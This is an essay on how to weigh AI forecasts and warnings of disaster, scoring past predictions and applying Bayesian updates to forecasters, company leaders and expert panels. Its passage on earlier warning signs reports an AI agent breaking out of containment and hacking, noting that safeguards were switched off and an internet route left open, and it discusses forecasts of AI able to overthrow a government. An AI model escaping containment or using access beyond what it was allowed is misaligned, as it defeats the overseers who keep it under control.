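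The premise is much stronger for AI's abilities than for AI disasters. Alexander wrote that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems, and AI agents have now hacked such systems. The chance of human extinction need not rise with those abilities, because defences may improve too. One commenter on Alexander's post argued that many people with good AI systems could probably stop one person with a somewhat better system. Another replied that the gap might be more like that between monkeys and a human, and that the defenders would also be fighting each other. Years without a disaster do little to settle this disagreement, because neither commenter expected trouble from the weak systems of those years.

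### Warnings with no date

A warning of disaster that gives no date can't be shown to be a false alarm. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against the AI safety community. They complain that it has no standard argument for critics to answer, and that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't give the evidence its title calls for. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and were answering people who had told them their work would destroy the world. They have a stake in the answer, but that doesn't make their objection wrong.

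Alexander's drug example doesn't answer this objection. The doctor named a dose in each warning, so the patient could at least see that 100 mg had been safe. No safe new model can disprove a warning that AI will be fatal at some unspecified level. One commenter on Alexander's post compared such warnings to the Gospel verse in which no man knows the day or the hour.

If years without a disaster don't count against someone who gives undated warnings, repeating the warning every year shouldn't earn that person trust either. It also helps to ask for a probability and a period, because the warner then commits to a claim that quiet years can count against. A person who thinks extinction by 2100 is as likely as not, and has no view about when, is in effect giving a risk of about 0.9% a year. Ten quiet years would lower a listener's credence in that view from 50% to about 48%.

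Undated warnings can also be tested by looking for signs that should come first. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago sceptical computer scientists, himself included, thought an AI takeover was implausible without many earlier signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, or AI solving the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Both things have now happened. Aaronson objects to colleagues who respond by naming some new achievement that would really change their minds.

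A sceptic who keeps moving the threshold is as hard to refute as a prophet who keeps moving the date. But the two signs differ in strength. The mathematics matches what the sceptics had described, while the escape was less dramatic than it sounds. Ball reports, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking for the test and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. People who imagined AI breaking out presumably expected it to defeat a serious attempt to contain it. Signs that AI is becoming powerful also support the warnings about its abilities more than the claim that it will kill everyone.

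Some recent warnings do have dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, the researcher who had helped Cotra, gives a one-in-three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. Suppose a listener considers Christiano's estimate and an estimate of 2% equally likely to be right. If November 2027 arrives without such an AI, the listener's credence in Christiano's estimate should fall to about 40%, and if the AI does arrive, it should rise to 94%. If companies slow down a lot, the forecast will be hard to score, because it only covers the case where they don't.

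### How recent forecasts have done

Todd scored forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 and found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Older forecasts mostly gave dates that were too early, which might lead a listener to expect the same of new ones. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

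| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
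| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one, which then continued.

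In mathematics, the researchers expected a wait of nearly thirty years and it took less than two, an error of about −4 when measured in doublings of the waiting time. Simon's error on chess was +2, meaning that it took four times as long as he predicted. Anyone who had moved the researchers' date later because of Simon's mistake would have made an already very inaccurate forecast less accurate.

These results are better evidence about present forecasters than the failures of the 1960s are, because they concern the same people and the same technology. But three of the five rows are about mathematics and programming, where a computer or an expert can check the answer, and AI has improved fastest on such tasks. Most forecasters, Todd included, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, so critics who say the promised upheaval in work hasn't come are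 still largely correct. Nobody has scored a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived.

Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI compared the median answers to a survey about 2025 with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts for an AI research test were also about right. The largest error was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was again too low, by 20 percentage points. People who follow AI closely can apparently forecast a year ahead fairly well, and when they have been wrong lately, they have expected too little progress.

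### Four present forecasters

The table applies the shared-bias model to four common kinds of forecaster. The judgements are rough, since nobody can measure the correlations in advance.

| Present forecaster | Old failures that count | Old failures that hardly count | Likely error now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving a date | The forecaster's own, in full | Other people's | Too early |
| Company leader with a stake | Other AI company leaders' | The founders' dates from the 1950s and 1960s | Slightly too early |
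| Newcomer who extrapolates measured trends | Moravec's, for the step from a measurement to a mind | Dates that came from judgement alone | Could be either |
| Expert panel | The panel's own recent forecasts | Most famous individual dates | Too late on tests, unknown for AGI |

#### The forecaster who keeps moving a date

In December 2025, with weeks left on his forecast that AGI would arrive by the end of that year, Elon Musk said it could arrive in 2026, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking. The economist Storm notes that in 2024 Musk had predicted AGI would probably arrive in 2025, or at least by 2026, so the new date was the later of the two he had already given.

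The same person made each forecast, so there is no need to guess at the bias. Suppose a listener reads "probably" as 60%, would otherwise put the chance at 5% a year, and starts with even odds that the forecaster is informed. One miss lowers the listener's credence that the forecaster is informed to 30%, a second to 15% and a third to 7%. After that, another forecast of "next year" should hardly change the listener's estimate.

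Someone who changes a date before it passes, and gives evidence for the change, is more credible than someone who changes it afterward. Kokotajlo has moved his median several times in both directions, and new measurements explain most of the recent moves. A listener can check whether those measurements were real and justified the change. If a date only moves later, and always by about as much time as has passed, the stated reasons probably don't explain the changes.

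#### The company leader

Critics such as the Institute for New Economic Thinking argue that the whole boom in AI investment rests on promises that superintelligence is near. That is a good reason to expect company leaders to name early dates, but a much weaker reason to reject those dates, because the leaders also see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to spend.

There is now a rough estimate of the bias. By Todd's rule of thumb, what leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen, or one to three times as long as predicted (an error of 0 to about 1.6 doublings). Amodei's forecast about code, for example, came true late. If the error stays that size, "two years" means two to six years. The rule comes from short forecasts in a period of fast progress, and it may understate the error for dates further away, where a leader has less inside knowledge and as much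 reason to be optimistic.

Simon and Minsky's forecasts add almost nothing to this. They had no company to finance and no growing trend to look at, only programs that could do a few clever things. If a current company leader's bias correlates with theirs at 0.1, the calculation used earlier, for four forecasts of events that took four times as long as expected, would move a five-year date about seven months later.

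#### The newcomer who extrapolates trends

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI is good at, because both reward persistence, wide knowledge and quick checking of results. Once AI can do that research, he expects many years of progress in a single year.

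Patel has no record of predicting dates that proved wrong, but he might be repeating the mistake Simon's generation made with chess, which was to treat one impressive ability as nearly the whole of intelligence. His reasoning can be tested on 1997, when Deep Blue won. It would not have predicted human-level AI soon afterwards, because Deep Blue could only play chess and could do nothing to improve chess programs, whereas the models that solve mathematics problems also write much of the code in AI research. His argument therefore avoids most of the old mistake, but it could still fail at the last step, from well-defined research problems to every field. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees little evidence that current systems can ask powerful new questions. Patel answers that AI companies need better results more than they need new theories.

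Moravec's forecast failed in a similar way, since the hardware arrived nearly on time but the machine intelligence he expected did not. People who extrapolate the length of software tasks that AI can finish also have to ask what reaching a given length will mean. They have an advantage because they measure what AI can do, while Moravec measured hardware speed and I. J. Good and Minsky had no measurements. A correlation of about 0.25 between their bias and Moravec's seems plausible, and by the same calculation it would add a year or two to a five-year forecast.

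Forecasters who extrapolate trends also have a recent record. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If that rate continued, the advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power. This suggests moving the dates modestly later, but the latest measurements suggest faster progress.

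Several people moved to earlier dates in the autumn of 2026, but their forecasts were not all independent. A commenter on Alexander's post suggested that it is a bad sign for a prediction when one person keeps repeating it, but a good sign when a growing number of people make it. The growing number is a good sign only if those people reached the prediction separately. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's report about Anthropic, so if that report is misleading, both forecasts will be wrong. Patel also wrote his essay with help from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

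Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, looked at much of the same evidence and was less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that AI will speed up its own development into an intelligence explosion within three years, and his median for full automation of work is 2040. Kokotajlo gives the explosion more than 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips for as long as an explosion requires, and he doesn't appeal to past false alarms. If the three years pass without an explosion, someone who began with equal credence in the two forecasts should have about 63% credence in Erdil's, taking his figure as 15% and Kokotajlo's as 50%. Both agree that even Erdil's figure is high enough for governments to need a plan.

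#### The panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning an AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

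One person's enthusiasm or investments have little effect on a panel's average, which removes much of what went wrong with the famous old forecasts. The closest precedent for LEAP, the 1972 survey of computer scientists, was also much more cautious than Minsky. The founders' failures therefore give almost no reason to distrust the panel. But averaging can't remove a mistake that most members share, and superforecasters and experts who read the same news don't provide independent support for a date near 2050.

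In its recent mistakes, the panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models. The panel has also raised its forecasts of AI's importance. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.5 to 7.9 in nine months, and the experts' rose from 7.9 to 8.1.

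Correcting LEAP's forecasts for its track record therefore means moving its dates for tests like these earlier. It is less clear that its date for AGI should also move, because the panel may underestimate how quickly AI improves on tests but be roughly right about how long AI will take to replace a lawyer. The survey also closed before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, which changed Patel's mind.

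The LEAP panel forecasts harm as well as dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major disaster by 2050. Some of the experts are industry leaders, but others are policy researchers and economists, so Jones's charge of advertising and Ball's doubts about industry insiders apply less to the panel as a whole than to people speaking from inside one AI company. But such a disaster would be far smaller than extinction, so a listener can believe the panel's warning and still doubt Hubinger's.
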